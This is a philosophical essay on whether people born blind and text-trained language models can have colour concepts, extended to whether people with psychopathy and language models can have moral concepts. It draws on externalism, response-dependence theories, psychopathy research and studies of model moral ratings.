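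A blind person who thinks polar bears are black would presumably also accept that she was wrong if she were told they are white. The sceptic can still say that she was thinking of "the colour that sighted people call black", because that thought was false too. Ball's point about other languages is more useful against the sceptic. Burge's patient and a doctor who speaks only Chinese can both believe that arthritis is a disease, though the doctor has no beliefs about the English word. In the same way, two blind people who share no language can both believe that coal is black. If each were thinking about a word in her own language, they would have no belief in common.

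Deferential possession is easy, perhaps too easy. On this account, someone who knows only that "mauve" is a colour word, and means by it whatever others mean, has the concept of mauve. The blind student who ordered Marmor's colours best and the one who ordered them worst both have the colour concepts, so the experiments have little bearing on who has them. Even Locke's imagined blind person, who thinks that "yellow" names a texture, might count as having the concept of yellow. Ball accepts that some people are too confused for us to say what they believe, and a person who thought all colours were textures might be one of them. The experiments do show that people born blind aren't confused in this way.

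### What Mary lacks

The best-known reason for thinking that some concepts require experience comes from Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical. Many physicalists reject that conclusion but agree that Mary learns something when she first sees red. They say that she gains a new concept, not a new fact. Similarly, someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer can learn that Samuel Clemens was a writer, although the same fact makes both beliefs true. Mary already knew in the room that tomatoes cause experiences of red, and after leaving it she can think about those experiences in a new way.

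Philosophers call the concept she is supposed to gain a phenomenal concept. On Ball's definition, such a concept refers to the property that makes experiences of a certain type what they are, and under normal circumstances a human being can possess it only after having an experience of that type. "Under normal circumstances" allows for exceptions such as miracles and brain surgery. Sighted and late-blind people meet this experience requirement for red, but people born blind do not. The requirement doesn't apply to language models, because it covers only human beings. But Ned Block, for example, thinks that a phenomenal concept uses a sample of the experience itself. On that view, anything without experiences lacks phenomenal concepts.

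Ball argues that there are no phenomenal concepts. Michael Tye, who had defended them in the 1990s, came to the same conclusion in 2009. Both apply Burge's reasoning to Mary, who can use the word "red" while still in the room. She can say, for example, that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red. Ball also has her say that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C, whereas Locke's blind man likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet.

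If sighted people express a phenomenal concept when they say these things, Mary must express different thoughts with the same words. She would then learn a huge number of things on leaving the room, including that what it's like to see red is not a number. It is hard to believe she didn't already know that. Ball also points out that after leaving, she could truthfully say that she used to wonder what it's like to see red and now knows. She seems to have learned the very thing she wondered about, so she must already have had the concept when she was wondering.

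Kim and colleagues note that blind people, unlike Mary, learn about colour within a community of speakers. Deference therefore applies better to them than to her. Mary has books and lectures, but blind people can ask what colour a shirt is, and others correct them when they get a colour wrong. Ball thinks even a "Lonely Mary", who worked out all her science with no one to talk to, could have the concept. She could identify the brain state that goes with seeing red and introduce a word for what it's like to be in that state.

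If Ball and Tye are right, anything Mary lacks must be something other than a concept. Ball lists several proposals about what she learns when she first sees red, without choosing among them. She might learn nothing, or she might gain abilities such as recognising and imagining red. She might become acquainted with the experience, as someone who has only read about a city becomes acquainted with it by visiting. Or she might learn something she can express only by pointing, such as "it's like *this*". On any of these views, a person born blind could have the concept of red without knowing what red looks like.

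A defender of phenomenal concepts can say that Mary has the concept of red only deferentially, and that full possession takes experience. Ball replies that relying on others doesn't normally stop anyone from learning. A doctor can teach Burge's patient that arthritis affects only joints. If Mary's grasp of red were partial in the same way, someone should be able to tell her what she is missing. The argument shows that Mary is not in the patient's position, but a defender can say that this difference is what makes colour special. Putnam could learn to tell elms from beeches with a field guide, but no book would teach Mary as much about red as seeing a ripe tomato would.

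Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, argues that Jackson's argument about Mary would need only minor changes even if we can have concepts of colour experience by deference. The proposal relies on mastery, a better grasp of a concept than bare possession. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, replies that no appeal to mastery is likely to work. But if Mary lacks only mastery, she still has the concept in the sense that the argument about people born blind requires.

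### What response-dependence requires

Even if red is a response-dependent concept, that doesn't by itself show that a person who never has the response can't have the concept. The biconditional specifies only which things are red. To conclude anything about who can have the concept, we need to know why the biconditional is true.

Menzies, in *Possibility and Conceivability*, contrasts two explanations of why something is red if and only if it looks red to normal viewers in normal conditions. According to Mark Johnston's explanation, this biconditional follows from the conditions for applying the concepts in it, so anyone who knows when to apply "red", "looks red", "normal viewer" and "normal conditions" can work out that it is true. The explanation requires a person to understand "looks red", but it includes no requirement that something has looked red to her.

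Philip Pettit's explanation starts from what people with the concept do. Ordinary people call things red mainly on the basis of their colour sensations. They also correct themselves and each other when their judgements conflict, and learn to discount how things look through coloured glasses or in odd lighting. The biconditional sums up these practices. According to Menzies, an advantage of this explanation is that people can have the concept of red without ever having thought about normal viewers. But it also makes colour sensations part of ordinary competence, which seems to exclude people born blind.

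Pettit's own description of what a learner must pick up, in *Looks as Powers* (2003), is less demanding. He lists several facts that anyone competent with "red" must be able to acknowledge. People find out whether things are red by observing them, or from others who have. Observation is usually right but not always, and when people disagree, something such as strange lighting or colour blindness explains the disagreement. People born blind can learn all of this, as Landau and Gleitman's Kelli had begun to do by the age of four.

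But Pettit's theory, as Yates summarises it, is stricter. A learner acquires the concept of red from examples that others point out, and starts with a disposition to call things red when, and only when, they seem red to her. A person born blind can't start there. She joins at the later stage, when people compare their judgements and resolve disagreements, and relies on sighted people for the judgements themselves.

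The best way to reconcile the two is to read Pettit's theory, which *Response-Dependence Theories* also sets out, as an account of how a community's word comes to stand for a property. Speakers can succeed in picking out a common property if most of them rely on how things look, even if a few rely on what the others say. It helps to separate two claims:

- Nobody can have the concept of red unless *someone* has had the experience of things looking red.
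- Nobody can have the concept of red unless *she herself* has had it.

Response-dependence gives some support to the first claim. Imagine an island where everyone has always been blind and nobody has met a sighted person. The islanders could build instruments to measure reflected light, but the many mixtures of wavelengths that look red to sighted people have little else in common, so the islanders would have no particular reason to group them under one name. If a sighted visitor taught them the word "red", they could use it to mean what the visitor meant. The biconditional doesn't rule this out, so anyone who accepts the second claim needs a separate argument for it, such as Peacocke's theory or the case of Mary.

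### Understanding "looks red"

To use the biconditional, a person born blind has to understand "looks red" without any memory of how red things look. She can do this by replacing the phrase with a description that contains no colour word. Something looks red to a sighted person if it gives him the kind of experience that sighted people normally have when they look at ripe tomatoes. She knows what tomatoes are, what looking is, and that people have experiences. She can therefore use the description to refer to the right experience, much as people who have never tried durian can use "the taste of durian" to refer to its taste.

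Whether this leaves anything out depends on what it is for something to look red. Many philosophers believe in qualia, qualities of experience whose nature is fully apparent to the person who has them. On this view, a blind person can refer to the quality that red things have for the sighted without knowing which quality it is. Pettit rejects qualia, mainly because they are supposed to have no hidden structure and a physical cause always has some. Believing in qualia would therefore mean denying that the world is entirely physical.

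Pettit proposes instead that looking red consists in what the object enables a person to do. A tomato looks red to someone if, just by seeing it, she can tell it apart from things that aren't red, sort it with things that are, and keep track of it as the light changes, and she is aware that seeing it lets her do this. A blind person lacks these abilities but can understand all of them. If Pettit is right, "looks red" has no further meaning that only a sighted person could grasp.

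This theory has its own difficulty, which matters most for the blind person. The way a lime looks also enables people to sort and track things. Looking red differs from looking green in that it enables people to sort red things rather than green ones, so she needs to know which things are red to tell the two looks apart. She can start from examples she has heard about, such as tomatoes and blood for red and grass for green. If she has only a few examples, or some of them are wrong, her understanding of "looks red" will be correspondingly poor. Object-colour knowledge therefore affects how well she understands the concept, even though it seemed unimportant to whether she had the concept at all.

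### First-hand and dependent possession

All this suggests two ways of having a colour concept. A person has the concept of red first-hand if she can tell from her own experience whether a new object is red. She has it dependently if she must ultimately rely on someone else's experience. She still relies on others if she uses a talking colour detector, because its makers had to set it to agree with what sighted people call red.

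Dependent possession is common, and it doesn't imply ignorance. Most people rely on botanists to identify elms and on physicists to identify quarks. A physicist born blind may know far more about red than a sighted three-year-old, even though only the child has the concept first-hand. But most people could learn to identify elms if they took the trouble, whereas a person born blind can't learn to identify red by sight. A late-blind person is in between, because she may remember how red things look but needs someone else to tell her the colour of a new coat.

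| Account of having the concept | Sighted | Late-blind | Born blind | Text-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the usual inferences | Yes | Yes | Some do, others only in part | Perhaps in part |
| Makes them and applies it on seeing red (Harman) | Yes | Yes, if she would still do so | Not in full | No |
| Judges things red because of how they look (Peacocke) | Yes | Yes, if she would still do so | Not in full | No |
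| Uses the word and defers to others (Burge) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Has had the experience (phenomenal concepts) | Yes | Yes | No | No, if it has no experiences |

The argument from the experiments succeeds if its conclusion is about dependent possession. Those who think the concept requires seeing don't dispute that people born blind can think about red in this way. Most deny only that people born blind have the concept in full. If the conclusion is about first-hand possession, the argument's first premise is false, because reasoning about red, however well, doesn't enable anyone to recognise it.

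### Whether a model's words refer

The idea of dependent possession is harder to apply to a text-trained model. A person born blind can use the word "red" to ask about a shirt she is holding and deciding whether to wear. She intends to mean what her friends mean by the word, and they treat her as someone who can be right or wrong. A model has only text, and philosophers disagree about whether its words refer to things in the world.

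Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and studies the messages two stranded people send each other. It learns the patterns well enough to take one person's place in casual conversation. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never come across bears or sticks. A person born blind is like the octopus only in colour and a few other visual matters. She knows sticks and tomatoes at first hand, and can connect colour words to them.

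Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to this kind of argument in 2022. They hold that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another, and that many meaningful words have no object to point to. On this inferential-role theory, a model whose internal states are related in the right ways would have some of the meaning of "red". The findings on colour similarity give the theory limited support. The internal states of text-only models only weakly match the arrangement of colours by similarity, and the model that gave the best answers was also trained on images.

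Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer even if the model knows very little. They imagine Luke, who reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats the claim. The claim is false, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through the article and earlier speakers to the man. A model's use of "red" has a similar history, since people who had seen red things wrote much of the text about red that it was trained on. The model's word may therefore refer to red, as Luke's refers to Peano.

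Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that this omits an important part of the theory it relies on. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker, held that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Luke has this intention, but it is an open question whether a model can intend anything, as Mandelkern and Linzen accept.

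Ostertag argues that a word's history also can't determine by itself what the word refers to. History may explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to a similar liquid on another planet, because only H₂O was present when people on Earth learned and used the word. But it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, which was also present every time because water contains it. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, Ostertag argues, because they mean slightly different things by "water" in different experiments. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept water that would ruin a study sensitive to isotopes.

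"Red" raises the same problem, because everything that people have correctly called red also had a surface and reflected light. Pettit's theory offers a solution for this word. "Red" stands for the property that makes things look red, because speakers relied on that look and corrected one another until they agreed. Sighted people have already reached that agreement. Ostertag's oxygen example therefore shows that history alone doesn't settle what a word first refers to, but not that a newcomer must add anything once others have settled it. Kripke's requirement is a more serious obstacle for models, but some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, deny that speakers need to defer to the community at all.

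In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general. Unlike "Peano", which picks out one man, "red" applies to countless things, including new ones that nobody has yet described. Past use ties the word to the red things of the past, but someone still has to judge whether it applies to a new thing.

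Even if a model's words refer, the model might not have the concepts they express. A recorded announcement that the red line is closed refers to a particular railway line, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker has concepts. Burge's account also requires the user of a word to think with it and accept correction. A chatbot will usually agree when someone tells it that it has got a colour wrong, but the correction normally leaves its network unchanged, so unless it has a separate memory it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. A blind woman who learns that her coat is green, not grey, can remember this and choose a different scarf.

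## Moral judgement in people with reduced moral feeling and in text-trained models

If philosophers are right to explain moral words in terms of feelings such as approval, guilt or anger, the moral counterpart of a person born blind would be someone who has never had those feelings. Psychologists have not found a group of such people, and the nearest they have studied is people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by little guilt or empathy, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. For text-trained models, the moral counterpart of predicting which colours people find alike is predicting which acts people condemn.

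Researchers usually measure psychopathy in offenders with a checklist that a clinician scores from interviews and official records. They use questionnaires for students and online volunteers.

### Moral wrongs and broken rules

A person could know that hitting and talking in class are both against the rules without knowing that they are wrong for different reasons. The moral/conventional task tests whether someone knows this difference. Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that children as young as three say talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but hitting is not, even with the teacher's permission. The task is more like asking why things have their colours than asking what colour a banana is.

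In 1995, James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten adults with psychopathy and ten other offenders. The other offenders distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but the psychopathic group as a whole did not. The psychopathic group were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. The usual explanation is that people who don't feel for victims fail to see suffering as a reason that still counts against an act when the authorities allow it.

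The direction of the errors doesn't fit this explanation well. Someone who thinks only rules make hitting wrong should say hitting is fine when the teacher permits it. Blair's participants instead tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. Blair suggested that these men, who were in custody, wanted to show they had learned the rules.

Suppose a list contains eight moral wrongs and eight conventional ones. A man who knows the difference but wants to seem reformed says that all 16 would be wrong whatever anyone said, and so does a man who can't tell the two kinds apart. Both get eight right. If the experimenter then tells them that only eight of the acts are moral wrongs and asks which, neither can condemn everything. The first man can get all 16 right, while the second has to guess and will get about eight.

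In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl used a forced-choice task to discourage strategic answers. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with people outside prison. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on the task, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

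Strategic answering is probably not the only reason the two results differ. A sample of ten people is very small, and in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser point out that the earlier experiments gave adults stories written for children. They also note that young people with psychopathic tendencies made the opposite mistake and judged most acts permissible. It is hard to see why a lack of feeling would make adults condemn too much and young people too little.

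But a forced choice is also an easier test, because it shows participants that there is a distinction to draw. A participant could pass by picking the acts that other people would condemn most strongly, just as a blind person can say which colours sighted people find alike.

### Harming one person to save several

Cima and colleagues used harder cases, on which society has no agreed answer. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch clinic and 35 men with no convictions. To check that the first group reacted less emotionally, they gave everyone a stressful task. The stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not reliably in the psychopathic offenders.

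The men then answered 21 dilemmas. In seven, the harm was impersonal, as when someone flips a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14, it was personal, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harm, and the groups did not differ reliably on either kind. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

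With so few people, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. A comparison of 14 people with 35 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more. The psychopathic offenders said yes more often than the other groups in eight of the eleven personal dilemmas that involved harming someone to benefit others, and by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of those eight.

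The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which is about what a person would choose, not what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether sacrificing someone was acceptable in each of ten dilemmas, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits said more often that they *would*, but they did not call it acceptable more often. This is more direct support than the Dutch result for the idea that people with psychopathy know what is right but don't care, although few students have severe psychopathy.

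People with psychopathy may also reach the usual answers through a different process. Cima and colleagues describe brain scans of people with psychopathy who answered these dilemmas much as others did. The scans showed less activity in the amygdala, which helps process fear and other negative emotions, and more in a part of the frontal lobes involved in deliberate reasoning. Scans of people born blind similarly suggest that they judge colour words through a different process from sighted people.

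### The average result

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas, and others used tests of moral reasoning, which ask, for example, which considerations matter most in deciding whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. These tests give low marks for self-interest and high marks for general principles. A positive correlation in the table means people with more psychopathic traits gave more unusual answers.

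| | Correlation with psychopathy | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .14 | 27 |
| Dilemmas | .16 | 17 |
| Moral reasoning | .10 | 11 |
| Published studies | .18 | 20 |
| Unpublished studies | .03 | 7 |

A correlation of .14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be too high, because the unpublished studies found almost no correlation, but the difference between published and unpublished studies fell just short of statistical significance. Correlations ranged from −.41 to .67 across samples.

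For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer. "Unusual" does not mean mistaken here, since utilitarians think that answer is right. Marshall and colleagues' average leaves out the moral/conventional task, so it can't settle the disagreement between Blair's result and the later one.

The researchers suggest that people with psychopathy may answer normally because they know, or can learn, what others expect, and quote a 1962 remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". The remark would also fairly describe someone born blind who can rank colours, but psychopathic people have more reason to hide what they think.

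In a second, smaller analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people say are relevant to right and wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26), fairness (−.17), purity (−.15) and authority (−.14). The correlation for loyalty was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers don't treat these differences as failures of understanding, since people without psychopathy also differ in these priorities. The pattern resembles that of the blind people who knew the colours of fruit but seldom used colour to pick the odd one out.

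### Rules and consequences

The standard dilemma can't show why someone agrees to sacrifice one person for five. He may care a great deal about the five, or he may not mind breaking the rule against killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers research that separates these explanations by varying the dilemmas. The versions differ in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action, and in whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

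The model behind this research has three parameters. A person answers according to the consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she prefers to do nothing with probability *I*, and otherwise acts. When the norm forbids an action whose benefits exceed its costs, the chance that she says yes is

*P* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

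Suppose *C* is .2 and the other two are .5, so that *P* is .4. *P* rises to .52 if *N* falls to .2, but also if *N* stays at .5 and *C* rises to .36. A researcher who used only this kind of dilemma could not tell whether someone cares less about rules or more about saving lives. A dilemma whose costs exceed its benefits can distinguish the two. The first *C* then drops out of the formula, and the chance of a yes is .32 for the person who cares less about rules and .16 for the person who cares more about saving lives.

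Across the studies in the review, psychopathy correlated −.45 with sensitivity to norms, −.15 with sensitivity to consequences and −.16 with the preference for doing nothing. People with more psychopathic traits are therefore no more utilitarian than others, and if anything less so, although researchers had often inferred the opposite from the standard dilemmas. These correlations also help to explain why Marshall's average was so small. In the standard dilemma, caring less about the rule makes people more likely to say yes and caring less about the consequences makes them less likely to, so the two effects partly cancel out.

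One of these studies bears on whether people with psychopathic traits know moral norms but don't care about them. The researchers asked some participants whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathy was related to weaker sensitivity to norms in both groups. If people with psychopathic traits knew the norms as well as others do, it should have affected only the first group's answers. The result suggests that they differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society accepts.

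Careless answering might account for some of this. People who click at random on an online survey will seem insensitive to both norms and consequences. They will also tend to get higher psychopathy scores, because most people score low on psychopathy questionnaires. This would happen whether the questions were about their own views or society's. The strong correlation with sensitivity to norms still counts against the view that psychopathy leaves moral judgement untouched, but it comes mostly from ordinary volunteers, not people with a diagnosis.

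### How psychopathy differs from blindness

People born blind have had at most a faint perception of light, whereas people with psychopathy have reduced moral feelings. Cima and colleagues classified anyone who scored 26 or more on the checklist as a psychopath, so a man who scored 25 counted as a non-psychopath though he may have felt hardly any more guilt than a man who scored 26. They also accept that the psychopathic offenders may have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to judge the dilemmas normally. Even a little moral feeling may matter, because a man who has felt guilty twice in his life may know what guilt is, just as Mary has to see only one ripe tomato to learn what red looks like.

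Whether people with psychopathy lack the experience behind the concept "wrong" also depends on which feeling defines it. If that feeling is guilt, they have had little of it, but if it is anger at being cheated or attacked, many of them may have had plenty. Colour doesn't raise this problem, because people generally agree that the relevant response to red things is a visual experience.

The checklist mixes lack of feeling with other traits, including impulsiveness and a criminal record. In *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), offenders' total scores had no meaningful relation to their moral decisions, but the separate components of psychopathy did, in different ways. Marshall and colleagues describe an unusual result from 29 violent offenders. Those with the shallowest feelings appealed to advanced moral principles more often than the others, while those who were more impulsive or antisocial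 did so less often. A low score on a moral test may therefore have little to do with lack of feeling.

Brain damage allows a closer parallel to the comparison between people born blind and the late-blind. Adults with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes often lose much of their capacity for empathy, guilt and embarrassment, but they had these feelings when they learned moral words. According to Cima and colleagues, such patients judge most dilemmas normally and differ mainly in being more willing to accept a personal harm, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, when it would save several others.

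In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before the age of 16 months. Unlike people injured as adults, these two reasoned poorly about moral and social questions. We would expect this if people need moral feelings to learn moral concepts but not to keep using them. However, the study had only two patients, and early damage to the frontal lobes could also have made it harder for them to learn rules of any kind. Colour researchers exclude people whose blindness comes from brain damage for much the same reason.

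Researchers cannot check a moral judgement the way they can check a claim about the colour of a banana. They can only compare a person's verdict on the footbridge dilemma with other people's verdicts, and someone who disagrees with the majority may be right.

### How well models predict moral ratings

Researchers also test language models by comparing their moral judgements with people's. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how moral or immoral the behaviour was in 464 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. The model's ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings. GPT-3.5 learned from text without images, and on the usual view it has never felt guilt or anger, so it lacks moral feeling more completely than anyone with psychopathy.

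Rough knowledge can produce a correlation of .95 if the scenarios vary widely. Suppose half the acts are good and half are bad, and people's average ratings cluster around 3 for the good acts and −3 for the bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A program that rated every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would correlate with people's ratings at about .95, even though it rated murder no worse than shoplifting. It would resemble a blind person who knows only which colours are warm and which are cool. GPT-3.5 may well have drawn much finer distinctions, but one overall correlation isn't enough to tell how fine they were.

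The model also had advantages that the colour-word embeddings lacked. OpenAI had trained it further on people's opinions of its answers, which would favour answers most people accept. Because the scenarios came from published research, some may also have been in its training text.

Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) later changed the meaning of some of Dillion's scenarios by altering only a few words. People's ratings shifted considerably, but the models' ratings shifted much less. The models had apparently relied partly on what such sentences are usually about. People born blind did better on the comparable colour test, in which they judged how likely invented gems and devices were to match in colour.

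Models can also change their verdict when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) put the same dilemmas to people and to several leading models, wording the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. They also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced these biases largely to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, rather than to the text it first learned from. Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed many answers.

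These failures make it risky to draw conclusions from a single version of a question. They don't show that the models know nothing about morality, since people's answers to dilemmas also depend on wording. Several of the newer models had learned from images as well as text, but that matters less here than for colour, because a picture doesn't show that an act is wrong in the way it shows that a banana is yellow.

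### Which wrongs are alike

Nearly all of these experiments test judgements of how bad an act is. The colour experiments closest to Marmor's test judgements of similarity instead, and a moral version would test whether subjects judge lying to be more like cheating or more like assault.

Patrick Schramowski and colleagues (2022) compared the internal states of text-trained models related to BERT for short phrases describing actions, some admirable and some terrible. The direction in which the states varied most ran roughly from things one should not do to things one should, and a phrase's position along it predicted how people rated the action. This is good evidence that text contains information about moral approval, much as it contains the information that blue is cold.

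However, a single direction can only place acts on a line from bad to good. Breaking a promise and damaging a neighbour's fence might sit at the same point on that line, though they are different kinds of wrong. To test for moral similarity structure, researchers could ask people and a text-only model how alike the wrongs are in every pair from a list, and compare the resulting maps. The wrongs on the list would need to be equally serious, so that knowing how bad each one is would not help.

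## Whether the colour findings carry over to moral concepts

People with little moral feeling, and text-trained models, often give the usual moral verdicts. Whether they have moral concepts is a further question, and the colour findings suggest an argument that they could:

1. Colour concepts are response-dependent. We explain red by way of the experience of something looking red.
2. People born blind never have that experience.
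3. Some people born blind have colour concepts all the same.
4. Moral concepts are response-dependent in the same way, with a feeling such as disapproval in place of the visual experience.
5. So a person can have moral concepts without ever having had moral feelings.

The first three premises together imply that a person can have a response-dependent concept without its defining experience. Extending this conclusion to moral concepts depends mainly on the words "in the same way". If wrongness depends on feeling in a different way than redness depends on looks, what is true of "red" may not be true of "wrong".

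Pettit holds that the look of red things explains only how redness got its name, and anyone who agrees will reject the first premise as stated. The argument can be restated to fit this view by saying that sighted people's experiences determined what "red" refers to, and that people's disapproval did the same for "wrong". But disapproval would then have to pick out one property about as consistently as looks pick out red, and people disagree far more about what to condemn than about which tomatoes are red.

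Since even people with psychopathy usually have some moral feeling, the conclusion is mainly about a possible person, and perhaps about text-trained models.

### Concepts that depend on other people

The third premise is safest if it means that some people born blind have colour concepts by relying on people who can see. But then the argument supports only the similar conclusion that someone without moral feelings could have moral concepts by relying on people who have those feelings.

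In 2000 the philosopher Alison Denham used the comparison with blindness to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. *Moral facts and suitably informed subjects* (McGonigal 2005) quotes a passage in which she imagines a man who can never make what she calls basic moral judgements. A person makes one when she sees that an act is cruel without working it out from a rule, much as she sees a few lines as a drawing of a rabbit. Denham thinks there is a case for denying that this man has moral concepts. He uses moral words as people born blind use colour words, in a way that is "parasitic" on other people's use.

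McGonigal adds that the sighted people a blind person depends on must actually exist. Suppose a Martian can detect some grouping of sounds that means nothing to us. We could not learn which sounds belong to it by asking ourselves what a Martian would say. We would have to spend time with a real Martian, who could point out examples and correct our guesses. Likewise, if there were no sighted people, it would be useless to tell a blind person to work out what they would call red.

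If this is right, and if moral concepts are response-dependent, then a society where nobody had ever felt guilt, sympathy or indignation could have rules and punishments but no moral concepts. The argument from colour would show only that not *everyone* with moral concepts needs moral feelings. That is still relevant to people with psychopathy, who grow up among people who feel guilt, and to text-trained models, which learn from what people who feel guilt have written.

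McGonigal also says the people we depend on must interact with us, which seems too strong. If every sighted person died tomorrow, blind people could keep using "red" correctly for a long time with their colour detectors and books. But they could not settle any question about red that the sighted had left open.

Some theories, including Denham's, make it harder to rely on others for moral concepts than for colour concepts. Denham defines moral facts by the judgements of an ideal person who knows everything relevant and can imagine each person's concerns from the inside, but she accepts that no such person exists. McGonigal objects that if we have to borrow our moral concepts from ideal judges, and we can't borrow concepts from people who don't exist, then nobody has moral concepts.

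He considers a possible reply for Denham, that real people do sometimes judge in ideal conditions, perhaps in simple cases, but can never be justified in believing that they are doing so. A person without moral feelings would then have someone to rely on but no way to identify them. A blind woman doesn't have this problem, since people with normal eyesight are common and easy to identify. If a theory defined "wrong" by what *ordinary* people disapprove of, reliable guides would be just as easy to find, but the theory would also imply that slavery was right wherever ordinary people approved of it.

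### Causing a response and meriting it

The fourth premise is most plausible on David Hume's account of virtue. Hazlett (2023) quotes Hume's definition of virtue as "a quality of the mind agreeable or approved of by every one" who contemplates it. Read literally, this definition makes virtue very like redness, because both depend on how observers respond.

John McDowell compared values with colours in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985). *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* lists three similarities that he and other defenders of the comparison rely on. We can't adequately explain what a colour or a value is without mentioning human responses. Yet both are there to be discovered, since a thing can be red or an act cruel when nobody notices. And we often perceive both without inference, as when we see at once that what some children are doing to a cat is wrong.

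But McDowell also insisted on a difference between colours and values, which he restates in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006). A red thing is disposed to cause a certain experience in us, whereas values are linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". A man who despises his neighbour can ask whether the neighbour deserves it, and if he can find no good reason, he has grounds to stop. No such question arises when a tomato looks red to him. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* quotes Andrew Fisher and Simon Kirchin, who point out that people can change their first reactions to cruelty over time by thinking about them, whereas thinking will not stop a red patch from looking red.

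This difference means that wrongness and redness are not response-dependent in quite the same way, so the fourth premise is false as stated. The argument could survive if the difference made moral concepts easier to have without the response, but would fail if it made them harder to have without it. The difference does not make values independent of us. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes McDowell's moral qualities as dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate people.

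David Wiggins' view is similar. In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987) he tries to hold that values depend on human sentiment without concluding that any sentiment is as good as another. *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」*, a Japanese introduction to the essay, describes the theory as centred on a sensibility that responds in particular ways to properties of objects. Wiggins thinks these properties and responses develop together. For example, people find certain things funny, notice what those things have in common, argue about doubtful cases, and come to laugh at some things more and others less. Someone who never laughed could follow the argument, but she would be joining a practice that other people's laughter had shaped from the start.

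In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as, roughly, whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which include imagining the thing as fully as possible. By "valuing" he means wanting to want something, as a smoker may want to want a walk more than a cigarette. This is different from feeling guilt or indignation. A man who has never felt guilty may still wish that he wanted different things, so on this theory he may still have the relevant response.

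On Lewis' theory, what counts as a value depends on who "we" are. If "we" means the speaker and people like her, then someone whose dispositions differ from other people's will correctly call different things values. A blind woman, by contrast, uses "red" to mean whatever looks red to the sighted, so the word applies to the same things for her as for them. Lewis concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed.

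Lewis does not base his theory on a close likeness between values and colours. Michael Smith approves of that decision in the symposium where the theory first appeared, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). A philosopher can therefore think that moral concepts depend on our responses and still doubt that we can learn anything about them from research on colour.

Another difficulty for the comparison is what would happen to values if everyone lost their moral feelings. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell cannot both defend the reality of values and answer John Mackie's objection that objective values would be too strange to exist. In reply, McDowell ties values to people *as we are*, including whatever abilities we need to recognise them, so that if we lost those abilities, cruelty would still be wrong but we would be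 "blind to values", just as tomatoes would still be red if we all lost our colour vision.

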